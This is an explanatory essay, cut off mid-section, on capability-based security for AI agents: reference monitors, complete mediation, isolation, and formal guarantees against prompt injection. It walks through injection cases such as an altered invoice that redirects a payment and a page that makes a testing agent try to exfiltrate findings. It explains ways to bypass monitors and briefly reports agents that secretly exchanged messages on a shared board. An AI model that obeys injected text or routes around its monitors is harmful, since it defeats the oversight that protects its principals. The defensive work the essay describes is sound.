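# What capability-based security for AI agents must assume: complete mediation, isolated state and correct access rules

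## Capabilities, AI agents and the gate that checks their actions

Capability-based security is a way of building computer systems in which a program can use a resource only by presenting a capability, an unforgeable reference or token that names the resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. The idea dates from the 1960s, and operating-system designers worked out most of its theory long before language models existed. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. It is meant to prevent unauthorised actions whatever the model proposes. This works only if every action passes through the component that checks capabilities, no user's session can reach another user's data or permissions, and the rule that the component applies permits only what somebody meant to permit.

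### How an agent acts, and how a document can steer it

A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer gives it the user's request and descriptions of some tools, which are functions that read a file, send a message or make a transfer. The model replies with structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary code around the model parses that text, runs the tool with whatever credentials the developer has provided, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model only proposes a transfer, and other code executes it. A capability design trusts no part of the agent runtime, which consists of the model, the code that drives it and every process that code starts.

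Suppose a small firm's office assistant, an agent of this kind, serves two employees, Ana and Ben. Ana asks it to pay the invoices that came in this week. The assistant opens the files in her folder, and their contents enter the same stream of text as her request. One invoice appears to come from a stationery supplier the firm has used for years, but an attacker has added a sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment must go to a new account. If the model follows that sentence, the assistant will propose a transfer to the attacker, and the proposal will look well formed.

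This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from the agent's principal. The principal, here Ana, is the person or organisation the agent acts for and whose authority it uses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) traces the weakness to the model's input, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the same learned computation. The markers that separate a developer's instructions from a retrieved document are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them, and the input contains no unforgeable record of where a sentence came from. The paper adds that the danger becomes acute when an agent reads untrusted input, has access to privileged data and can act on the outside world. The office assistant needs all three to do its job.

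### Authority that a program has to name

Most software bases a program's permissions on who is running it. A word processor that Ana starts can open any file Ana can open, including those that have nothing to do with her letter. Ambient authority is the usual term for permission that a program has because of who runs it, without presenting a specific capability. In the simplest version of the office assistant, the tools log in to the file server and the bank under one service account, which can open both employees' folders and pay anyone. If the assistant follows an instruction contained in an invoice, it acts with all of that account's permissions.

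The alternative goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who introduced the word "capability" in 1966, as *Early Capability Architectures* recounts. They designed a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that ran several people's programs at once. Each running process had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated whether the process could read, write or execute it. The process referred to a capability by its position in the list, so it could not name an object that the list left out. It could change the list only through operations that the supervisor provided. A process could also start a subordinate process with an empty list and then copy capabilities into that list, but only from its own.

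That last arrangement suits an agent. A session starts with no permissions and receives the few that its principal chooses to grant. Ana's capabilities let the assistant read files under /invoices/ana, send mail within the firm, and pay listed suppliers up to 500 euros in total. Ben's let it read files under /invoices/ben and send mail within the firm, but not make payments.

The best-known illustration of why programs should name the authority they use is an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Hardy calls the story nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so Hardy and his colleagues gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system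 allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

The compiler's code was correct when it was written. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which it was using for each file. He notes that checking for the billing file's name would miss other sensitive files, while banning writes to the whole directory would block users who were entitled to write there. The engineers did add a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but they soon met applications that needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler holds one for the statistics file, the user gives it another for the debugging output, and the compiler specifies which one it is using for each write. A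 user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

An agent running on a service account has the same confused deputy problem as Hardy's compiler, but it is more exposed because it takes whole instructions from strangers, while the compiler took only file names. Capabilities also protect the agent less completely. A programmer fixed in advance which capability the compiler would use for each write, whereas the agent's model chooses at every step, and an injected sentence can influence that choice. The assistant may still misuse any access Ana gave it, but it cannot go beyond that access.

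### The reference monitor

A capability restrains a program only if another component, the gate, checks it before the program acts. The security literature calls this gate a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, gives three requirements for it. The gate must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs, and it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete.

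Anderson gives a reason for each requirement. Tampering destroys the check. Any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the monitor. If nobody can establish that the monitor works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system. His example was GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when it was doing a user's work. If the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

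*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states Anderson's second requirement as the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The paper also treats as suspect any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For an agent, complete mediation means that every protected read and every effect passes the gate before it happens. An effect is any change the agent runtime causes outside itself or any information it sends to an outside party.

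The trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure can break the guarantee. For the office assistant, these are the gate, the record of who holds which capabilities, the list of suppliers, the running total of Ana's payments, the code that carries out approved transfers, the login that verifies Ana's identity, and the underlying operating system and hardware. (Anderson also assumed reliable identification of users and working hardware.) The main appeal of this arrangement is that the language model is not part of the trusted computing base, because nobody knows how to analyze a large model in the way Anderson required.

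### A present-day capability, field by field

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a current system on this pattern. It stands between an agent and its tools, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting models to software. A policy engine examines each call that the model proposes and, if the call passes, issues a signed token. A gateway checks the token immediately before it forwards the call to the tool. For a bank transfer, their example policy gives the main fields these values:

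| Field | Value for a transfer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | write | The token serves for no other kind of operation |
| Resource | the bank account's transfers | The token opens nothing else |
| Agent and session | whichever agent and session made the request | An agent in an unrelated session cannot use the token |
| Declared intent | "pay_bill" or "send_payment" | The engine refuses any purpose missing from this short list |
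| Number of uses | 1 | A second transfer needs a second token |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue | A leftover token soon becomes worthless |

Dennis and Van Horn made capabilities unforgeable by keeping them where programs could not modify them. AgentCap instead uses a digital signature, so changing any field invalidates the token, but the token can still be copied. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as a ticket whose presentation is enough to prove the right, but the AgentCap gateway also checks which agent is presenting the token, whether anyone has revoked it and whether any uses remain.

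Two of the fields restrict less than their names suggest. The model itself supplies the declared intent, so an assistant under an attacker's influence can propose a fraudulent transfer and declare it as "pay_bill". Suresh and Gao make clear that the field only ties a token to one of the uses that the policy's author has approved in advance, and is not evidence of good purpose. The number of uses limits only how many calls can be made, so one permitted transfer could be for any sum. Their policy grammar has no field for an amount, so enforcing Ana's ceiling of 500 euros would need an extension.

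Another line of the policy protects against redirected payments by marking the recipient as a security-sensitive argument. During the session, the system records which sources have supplied each value, and it rejects a recipient supported only by untrusted content, such as a payee who appears only in the free text of a document. A payee whom Ana names in her request passes this check.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with 949 attacked cases. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run. The policies fitted the test closely because the researchers wrote them from the benchmark's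 own descriptions of tools and tasks, though they froze them before the runs. A firm cannot list its employees' future requests as completely.

Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o targeted the text of the assistant's reply, which a gate on tool calls does not check. The others used arguments that the policy had not marked as sensitive or document fields that it had not labelled as untrusted. In those cases the gate enforced its policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete. The threat model excludes attacks that bypass the gate, since Suresh and Gao assume that an adversary cannot get round the mediated interface.

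### The altered invoice at the gate

Ana's session has already paid out 180 euros, and the genuine stationery bill is for 240. The firm keeps its supplier list, with one account number per supplier, where the agent runtime cannot change it. When the assistant proposes a payment under Ana's capability, the gate checks that the receiving account is on the list and that the new payment and earlier ones total no more than 500 euros.

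With an unaltered invoice, the account is on the list and 180 + 240 = 420, so the gate allows the payment and raises the running total to 420. With the altered invoice, the model follows the injected sentence and the assistant proposes paying 240 euros to the new account. The gate denies the request because that account is not on the list.

The gate did not read the invoice to reach that result. It did not classify any text as suspicious or estimate whether an attacker had manipulated the model, and it would have refused the same transfer if Ana had typed the account number herself. That is a real inconvenience when a supplier does change banks, because payment has to wait until someone updates the list. It is also the source of the protection. A cleverer sentence works better on the model, and the model has no part in the decision. Had the invoice asked for Ben's files, or for a copy of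 Ana's to go to an outside address, the refusals would have been just as dull: no capability in Ana's session names /invoices/ben, and her mail capability stops at the firm's own addresses. (Whether Ben could learn something about Ana's work by a less direct route is a question of noninterference, the property that what one party does makes no difference to what another can observe.)

If the altered invoice instead kept the supplier's true account and raised the bill to 320 euros, the total would be exactly 500 and the gate would allow the payment. Ana's capability specifies whom the assistant may pay and how much in total, but not how much she owes.

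### Why the boundary goes outside the model

An alternative is to train models to ignore injected text, and developers have made progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026), attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tried. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic also reports that added safeguards cut the success rate against an earlier model, Opus 4.5, from 8.0% to 1.4% in its browser extension.

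These are failure rates, and a failure rate of zero in a sample is still an estimate. No successes in 129 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. That bound holds only for attacks like those in the sample, and attackers can use others. Success rates are much higher when researchers let the attack adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of the defences it examined, many of which were originally reported to have rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rising from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap persists in newer models. The most resistant model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection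 Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker's budget was limited and 66% at the largest budget.

Checks outside the model have done better so far, but the evidence for them is thinner. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and the only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces tool permissions outside the model. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than a standard attack (4.2%). The researchers call the contrast with in-model defences suggestive, not conclusive, because they used one weak attack on one weak model. Progent also uses a language model to write its policies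 as it runs, so an external check can still depend on a language model's output.

Bhattarai and Vu want the model kept out of the gate entirely. They argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model separates commands from data, because a model that judges a sentence by its content can always meet content that makes it treat data as a command. They present this as a theorem, but the proof is a sketch, and its key step relies more on the history of similar flaws in databases and web pages than on mathematics. Their case needs only the weaker claim that nobody has proved that any trained model resists every injection, and a lower failure rate is not such a proof.

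Bhattarai and Vu divide each action into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a gate that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and trusted code executes what the gate approved. They ask for the gate to be deterministic, but a language model with its random sampling switched off is close to deterministic and still as open to injection. It matters more that a person can read the gate's whole rule, and that an attacker's text reaches the gate only as a value to compare, such as an account number or an amount. Bhattarai and Vu claim that injected text may still produce unsafe suggestions but cannot produce a forbidden action through a tool that the gate controls. Their theorem holds only under certain conditions, one of which is complete mediation.

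## How the guarantee follows from three assumptions

Bhattarai and Vu attach conditions to their theorem, as do other researchers who have proved similar results. The argument behind these proofs is that if mediation is complete, state is isolated and the access rules are correct, then every effect an agent causes is one its principal had authorised, whatever the agent tries to do.

### The claim and its premises

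Take any finite run of the system, possibly covering several sessions, and number its effects e₁, e₂, …, eₙ in the order they happen. For each effect eₖ, let pₖ be the principal for whom the agent acts and cₖ the capability it presents. Let sₖ be the records that the gate reads when it decides on eₖ, such as who holds which capabilities, which suppliers are on the list and how much each person has spent, and let sₖ(p) be the part of those records that concerns a principal p.

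The access predicate, allow(c, e, s(p)), is the rule that the gate evaluates. A separate predicate, authₖ(p, e), means that at step k the effect e lies within what p has really granted, after counting what the agent has already done under that grant. No program computes auth. It is the standard for judging whether the gate decided rightly. The guarantee is then:

authₖ(pₖ, eₖ) for every k from 1 to n.

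Ana's grants can permit actions she would not want. The inflated bill from the previous section, for instance, counts as authorised because it stayed within her limit.

Call p's records accurate when they match what p has granted and what the agent has done under those grants. The premises are:

- Mediation: for every k, allow(cₖ, eₖ, sₖ(pₖ)) holds, and the gate establishes this before eₖ runs.
- Isolation: for every k and every principal p, if sₖ₊₁(p) ≠ sₖ(p), then the change came from eₖ with pₖ = p, or from an edit by someone entitled to make it.
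- Correctness: for every k, p, c and e, if sₖ(p) is accurate and allow(c, e, sₖ(p)) holds, then authₖ(p, e) holds.

Isolation allows Ana's own effects to change her records, because a payment has to raise her running total. It also allows edits by people entitled to make them, such as the firm's bookkeeper adding a supplier. The proof will show that Ana's effects are authorised, so her records change only through authorised actions.

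Besides the three assumptions, the guarantee requires that the records are accurate when the run starts and that trusted code updates them with every allowed effect and every entitled edit before the gate makes its next decision.

### The proof

The proof shows by induction on k both that the records sₖ are accurate for every principal and that pₖ authorised eₖ.

For k = 1, the records are accurate by the bookkeeping condition. By mediation, the gate allowed e₁ based on those records. By correctness, when the records are accurate, the gate allows an effect only if the principal authorised it, so p₁ authorised e₁.

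Suppose both facts hold for some k. By isolation, only eₖ and entitled edits have changed anyone's records since the gate decided on eₖ, and eₖ can have changed only pₖ's records. Because pₖ authorised eₖ and trusted code recorded it, sₖ₊₁ is also accurate. Mediation and correctness then apply to eₖ₊₁ as they did to e₁, so pₖ₊₁ authorised it, which completes the proof.

The induction matters most when an effect changes permissions. If an unauthorised effect could add a supplier to Ana's list, the records would be wrong from then on, and the gate, applying its rule correctly, would approve later payments to that supplier.

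The proof does not depend on the model, its training or the text it has read. The conclusion holds whatever requests the agent makes and whatever capabilities it presents. The same argument covers protected reads if the sequence lists them alongside the effects.

### Removing one premise at a time

None of the premises follows from the other two, as three short traces show. In each trace, Ana's session has already paid out 180 euros.

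Mediation alone fails if the assistant's spreadsheet tool can load data from a web address without going through the gate. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her invoices, one of which contains an injected sentence. The assistant reads the invoices, which the gate allows. The spreadsheet tool then sends figures from them to an outside server. Nobody's records have changed, and the access predicate is correct. It would have returned "deny", because none of Ana's capabilities covers an outside address, but the gate never received the request. Routing the feature through the gate or removing its network access would fix this.

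Isolation can fail while the other two assumptions hold. Suppose Ben has let the assistant keep notes on suppliers, and the software stores those notes in the same table as the supplier list that the gate reads for Ana. A copy of the altered invoice reaches Ben's folder, and in his session the assistant notes down the attacker's account number for the stationery supplier. Ben's grant covers note-keeping, so the gate allows this, but the new entry replaces the genuine account number in Ana's list. When Ana's session later proposes paying 240 euros to the attacker's account, the gate finds the account on the list and a total of 420 euros, so it allows the payment. Mediation was complete because the gate checked both effects. The rule was also correct, because it was the one the firm intended and correctness covers only decisions made on accurate records. The fix is to store each principal's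 records separately and to take the principal's identity from the login, never from the request.

To see why the access predicate must be correct, suppose it compares each payment, instead of the total, with 500 euros. The assistant pays one listed supplier 240 euros and another 300. Each payment is below 500, so the gate allows both, and Ana's session has now spent 180 + 240 + 300 = 720 euros. This happens even though every payment went through the gate and nobody tampered with the records. Someone has to notice that the rule differs from what Ana meant before it can be corrected.

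### Why the proof does not cover getting the work done

The guarantee is a safety property, which in computer science means that every violation appears at a definite point in a finite record. If a run contains an unauthorised payment, the record up to and including that payment shows the violation, and nothing later can undo it. A gate suits such properties because it examines each effect before it happens and can block the one that would complete a violation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) cites Fred Schneider's 2000 work for the general result that safety properties are the class of properties that a mechanism can enforce by checking each step.

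"Ana's invoices will eventually be paid" is a liveness property, a claim that something good eventually happens. No finite record can violate it, since the payment might still come after the record ends. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the parallel example of a security-testing agent that will eventually find a vulnerability. The paper's monitor can allow or block an effect but cannot insert, reorder or delay effects, so it cannot make the agent succeed. The paper notes that monitors with wider powers can enforce some policies outside the safety class. A gate that refuses everything satisfies the guarantee, because the sequence of effects is then empty.

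Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, keep task completion out of their safety rule. They require that any allowed set of active permissions stays allowed when one of them is removed or narrowed. A requirement to finish the task would not meet this condition, because removing a permission can make the task impossible.

The theory predicts that two gates can satisfy the same guarantee and differ greatly in how much work gets done, and tests by Ma and Schmid (2026) fit that prediction. In *SecureClaw*, they compared their system of that name with several others on 2,000 attacked tasks from Agent Security Bench, using one small model, GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, 91.65% of the attacks succeeded. SecureClaw and another system, Faramesh, both reduced that to zero, but the benchmark's utility score was 88.9% with SecureClaw and 3.7% with Faramesh.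 In a separate test, Ma and Schmid switched off the hints that SecureClaw returns after a refusal, such as a suggestion to save a draft instead of sending it. Utility fell from 86% to 70%, and no attack succeeded with or without the hints. Ma and Schmid designed the system they were testing, so these are not independent results.

Deadlines are a partial exception. "The contract has closed by day 30" is a safety property, because a contract still open on day 31 violates it. Ciliberto and colleagues enforce such a clause by adding a trusted control routine that can act without the agent. When time runs short, the routine starts an agreed termination procedure, such as a refund. This ensures either settlement or termination begins by the deadline, but not that the agent finishes the job.

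### A published proof: a penetration test under contract

David and colleagues apply the same kind of argument to penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's computer systems with the client's permission to find their weaknesses. An agent doing this work must be able to attack, but only the agreed targets and only by the agreed methods. The operator writes these limits into an alignment contract. A monitor, which is the gate in this setting, admits an event only if five clauses hold:

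1. The target is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. The contract does not expressly forbid it.
4. For each limited resource, the cost of the event plus the cost of all earlier admitted events stays within the budget.
5. Every declared flow of information goes to a destination that the contract permits for that class of data.

Their example is an engagement letter for a web audit. It covers all subdomains of the client's domain and permits only GET requests, which fetch a page, and HEAD requests, which fetch only a page's headers. It rules out local file operations and new processes, sets a limit of 10,000 requests, and restricts reports to the operator's dashboard. The agent then proposes six requests:

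| Request | What the agent proposes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET to the client's API server | allow | All five clauses hold |
| 2 | HEAD to the client's login server | allow | All five clauses hold |
| 3 | GET for an administration page on the API server, which replies with a redirect to another domain | allow | The server named in the request is in scope |
| 4 | GET to the redirect's destination | deny | The other domain is out of scope |
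| 5 | POST to the API server, carrying input meant to make its database run a command | deny | The contract does not allow POST |
| 6 | GET that would carry the findings to an attacker's server | deny | The target and the destination for the data are both out of scope |

Request 6 results from prompt injection by a page on the API server, which contained hidden instructions to send the findings away. The monitor blocks it for the same kind of reason as request 4, regardless of why the agent proposed it. After all six decisions, the agent has used three of its 10,000 requests, because the monitor computes the budget from a history that excludes denied requests.

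The monitor denies request 5 because of its method, not its harmful content. An event records a request's server, port, protocol, method and size, but not the page requested or the data sent, so the monitor cannot distinguish a harmless GET from a harmful one to the same server. David and colleagues leave such content to a second layer of checks, which they describe as bypassable and for which they claim no formal guarantee.

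Their soundness theorem is that Run(P) satisfies the contract for every finite list P of proposed events, where Run(P) is the list that remains after the monitor removes the inadmissible ones. In the example, Run(P) consists of requests 1, 2 and 3. The proof is again by induction. An empty list satisfies any contract. If the list so far satisfies the contract, it still does after the next proposed event, because a denial leaves the list unchanged and an approval adds an event that the monitor has just found admissible.

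This is an easy theorem, since the monitor by definition adds only admissible events. The harder question is whether a real system behaves like Run(P), and David and colleagues cover that with what they call the Effect Observability Assumption. It obliges whoever deploys the monitor to ensure three things:

- Every real effect of the kinds the contract covers produces an event that describes it correctly.
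- Every such event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and nothing can carry out the effect after a denial.
- Each event declares all the information flows that the deployment has chosen to control.

A monitor's location affects whether it can meet these obligations. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect which server a program contacts, but not whether an encrypted request is a GET or a POST. A contract that limits HTTP methods therefore needs a monitor that checks requests before they are encrypted, such as one in the wrapper around a tool.

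The Effect Observability Assumption is a detailed version of the mediation assumption. The isolation assumption is less explicit. The theorem assumes that the contract stays fixed for the whole engagement and that only the monitor can add to the history, and David and colleagues separately assume that nobody can tamper with the monitor. Their example has one operator and no counterpart to Ben, so it does not address whether one principal's session could alter another's records.

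The argument does not assume full correctness, so it shows only that the effects satisfy the contract as written, which may differ from what the client agreed to. For example, "all subdomains" does not specify what to do about a subdomain that points to another company's servers. David and colleagues settle such cases before enforcement by translating domain names into a fixed set of addresses and ports under a stated policy. The deployer must repeat the translation when the addresses change.

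#### Why the monitor checks effects one at a time

David and colleagues show that no general procedure can inspect tools in advance and admit exactly those that will never attempt a forbidden effect. A tool could simulate an arbitrary program and attempt something forbidden only if that program stops. Deciding whether the tool is safe would then require deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Advance analysis can still be conservative and reject some harmless tools along with the unsafe ones. A run-time monitor avoids the problem because it only has to check each effect as the tool attempts it, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply if a tool can act without going through the monitor.

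Real engagements may also have to satisfy more than one contract, such as the client's terms and the testing firm's own policy. David and colleagues combine two contracts by keeping only the targets, effects and disclosures that both permit, forbidding whatever either forbids, and using the smaller of each pair of budgets. They prove that a run satisfying the combination satisfies both originals, provided the two contracts track the same resources and measure resource use and information flows in the same way. Otherwise, a run can satisfy the combination but violate the second contract, because the combination uses only the first contract's accounting. For example, if the first contract limits requests and the second limits bytes, nothing checks the byte limit.

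#### What Lean has checked

David and colleagues checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. This gives strong grounds for believing that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions as encoded. It rules out an error in the induction, though that was never the most likely source of failure. Lean has not checked whether a deployed monitor detects every effect, whether its event records are right, or whether the contract matches what the operator wants. David and colleagues call these deployment obligations. They present a formal model and did not build or test an enforcement system.

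### What other designs assume

Three other designs from the same year depend on more assumptions. Ma and Schmid bind each approval to one exact request. Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to provide a machine-checkable proof with every tool call. Zhu and Wang control when an agent may start using something it has acquired, such as a rented server or a new credential. None of these papers, nor the one by David and colleagues, groups its assumptions under mediation, isolation and correctness, so some of the placements below are judgement calls.

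| Design | Mediation | Isolation | Correctness | Added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David and colleagues | Every covered effect produces a correct event and reaches the monitor first | Nobody can tamper with the monitor; the contract stays fixed | The contract is taken as written; events declare the flows it controls | None beyond a correctly built monitor |
| Ma and Schmid | Every external action and every sensitive read goes through trusted components | Attackers have not compromised the trusted components; each data reference belongs to one caller and session | The deployer has classified the sensitive fields correctly | Clocks stay nearly in step; a crash does not erase the record of used approvals |
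| Ciliberto and colleagues | A call runs only with an accepted proof; the agent has no other way to act | The agent cannot alter the protected state or a running tool | The contract's clauses imply the protection the parties want | The proof checker is sound; tool models cover every state a tool can reach; trusted control starts and keeps the contract within its clauses; records describe the world truthfully |
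| Zhu and Wang | Every acquisition, activation and protected effect goes through a broker | Nobody can forge grants or records; every alias leads to one true identity | Rules implement their stated meaning; unknown properties count as the worst case or cause refusal | Storage survives crashes; permissions are current at the moment of use; outside providers can confirm what happened to an order |

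Most of the added conditions state bookkeeping requirements that the short proof assumed, such as durable storage. Suppose the gate allows Ana's payment of 240 euros and the bank carries it out, but the machine crashes before trusted code raises her total from 180 to 420. After the restart, the gate reads 180 and allows a further 300, since 180 + 300 = 480 is within the limit. Ana's session has now spent 720 euros. This is the same overspend as in the trace with the faulty rule, but here an out-of-date record caused it even though the rule was correct.

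Fresh approvals address the risk that permission changes between a decision and its effect. If Ana withdraws the assistant's permission to pay after the gate has approved a transfer but before the bank receives it, the approval rests on a grant that no longer exists. Ma and Schmid limit this risk with approvals that expire and work only once. This requires reliable clocks and a lasting record of used approvals. Zhu and Wang go further and check the permission again in the same step that accepts the effect.

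Isolation relies on authentic records and true identities. If the firm's system knew Ana under two names and kept a separate total for each, she would have two limits of 500 euros, even though no session had touched another's data. Zhu and Wang guard against this by requiring that every alias resolve to one identity and that the system refuse a request when the identity is unclear.

The condition that Ciliberto and colleagues call fidelity is a larger addition. The short proof treats the gate's records as accurate, but the bank may charge an extra fee on a payment that the records show as within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore prove separately that the recorded state always obeys the contract and that the world itself stays safe. The second result also assumes that the records remain a valid description of the world and that obeying the contract is enough to protect what the parties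 care about. For Ana, the system could meet both assumptions by recording the maximum cost of each payment, including fees, and keeping the total of these maximums below 500 euros.

### Sufficient, not necessary

The premises are enough to establish the guarantee, but a system can be free of unauthorised effects without them. For example, an agent with no gate might happen never to cause any. Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolating the agent is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Their isolation lemma lets them analyse a tool without considering which agent is present. They would also accept an agent with direct access to a service, provided that every effect possible through that access keeps the required properties. The office assistant could write straight to a scratch folder, for instance, if Ana and Ben had both accepted any content there and the gate never read from it. The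 argument for allowing this has to cover everything the agent could write, however unlikely.

When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but an unauthorised effect may not have happened. If an engineer discovers that the spreadsheet tool had an unchecked network connection for a month, the proof does not apply to that month. The firm then has to use other evidence, such as network logs, to find out whether anything left through the connection. The gate's own log would not include this traffic, because it never passed through the gate.

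## Sending every effect through the gate

In the earlier trace, the spreadsheet tool leaked Ana's figures because nobody had noticed that it could open a network connection. Complete mediation therefore starts with an inventory of the routes by which an agent runtime can change something outside itself or pass information to somebody. The firm must then decide where on those routes to place the gate. The placement affects what the gate can check and what happens if the inventory is missing a route.

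### An inventory of routes

Tools are easy to list, because a developer had to describe each one to the model. Most other routes run beneath them. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that many serious failures of coding agents, which edit files and run programs, are old operating-system problems that chains of tool calls merely speed up. These problems arise where the system resolves a file path, starts a process or connects to a server, and the description of a tool call may mention none of those steps. For the office assistant, the inventory would need at least these entries:

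- Tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment.
- Files. A path can lead somewhere other than its text suggests, because folders can contain links to other places. Some files are also programs that run later, such as the scripts that version-control software starts whenever someone saves a change. The gate has to check the location that the path finally reaches, at the moment the file opens.
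- Network traffic. A server name can pass a check and then lead to a machine inside the firm's own network. The repair is to look up the address once, check it, and connect to that address only.
- Child processes. A program that the agent starts usually inherits its environment, including any passwords stored there, and can start further programs.
- Messages to other agents. Two agents with different permissions can pass data through a file in a shared folder although neither takes a forbidden step on its own. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board.
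- Content that a user's screen fetches automatically. If Ana's chat window loads an image whose address appears in the assistant's reply, her own computer contacts that address, and the address can contain data. The window should load nothing remote, or load it through the gate.
- Traffic to the model's provider. Whatever the assistant reads also goes to the company that hosts the model, unless the firm runs the model itself.

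### A wrapper around each tool

The simplest place for the gate is a wrapper, code that runs before the tool and gets a decision on whether to allow the call. AgentCap works at this level. At this point the request still has a name and labelled arguments, so a rule can refer to a payment's recipient or amount. Ana's 500-euro limit takes one line in a payment wrapper. A check on raw network traffic would first have to reconstruct the payment from the bytes.

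*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) points out that a check on declared tools cannot reach a script that the agent writes and runs, so complete mediation becomes an assumption about the deployment. It cites FORGE, a system whose checks exclude raw network connections and the effects of shell commands. A shell is a particular problem because one approved call can start a program with any number of effects, and the wrapper receives only the text of the command.

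When a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool still works. No error appears and users have no reason to complain, so the gap can last for months. The spreadsheet tool had this kind of gap.

### A gateway that alone holds the credentials

A firm can make such omissions visible by taking the passwords and keys away from the agent runtime. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, give them to a separate program on the same machine, the broker, which uses them on the agent's behalf and never hands them over. A request goes through these steps:

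1. The agent opens a session. The broker learns from the operating system which process is calling, so the process cannot simply claim an identity.
2. The agent asks for a capability with a narrow scope, such as sending POST requests to one path on one server.
3. The broker's policy engine grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session.
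4. The agent presents the handle with the data it wants to send. It adds a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so that nobody can record the message and use it again.
5. The broker checks the session, the handle's expiry and quota, and the request itself. If everything passes, it adds the credential and carries out the action.
6. The broker records the decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

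For a web request, the broker checks the method, server, path, size and headers, and then compares the body with a declared structure. It rejects any authorisation header the agent supplies. It is stricter with SSH, the usual way to run commands on a remote machine. The broker runs the command itself from an approved template with a limited number of arguments, and it compares the remote machine's key with one recorded in the capability, so a redirected connection fails. Jin and colleagues considered giving the agent a signing service instead, but decided its misuse would be too hard to limit.

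The broker builds each request before encrypting it, so it can read as much as a wrapper can. It is also safer than a wrapper when a developer forgets to connect a tool. A payment tool that isn't connected to the broker has no bank password, so the payment fails and somebody will notice.

But this protects only resources that require a credential. The spreadsheet tool needed none to send Ana's figures to an attacker's server, which accepts data from anyone. A copy of the bank password left in a configuration file would also reopen the direct route to the bank. CapSeal relies on the operating system to keep processes apart and assumes that the attacker does not control the machine. It also does not cover isolation between tenants (separate users or organisations sharing one broker), so a broker that served both Ana and Ben would need further protection.

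### The boundary of the sandbox

The gate has to sit below the tools to cover effects that need no credential. An early approach was to intercept system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system's kernel to open a file or a connection. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) drew on his work on such a tool to explain how it can fail. For example, the tool can overlook an indirect path to a resource, or a request can change between the check and the kernel's action. A check in the kernel is hard to avoid because every program needs the kernel to reach the outside world. However, it cannot read an encrypted request, as the previous section noted.

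Kairos moves the gate further out. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the gate runs on the host computer. Three channels connect the two:

- The file channel gives the agent a view of the user's working folder. The originals stay read-only, and all changes go into a separate layer.
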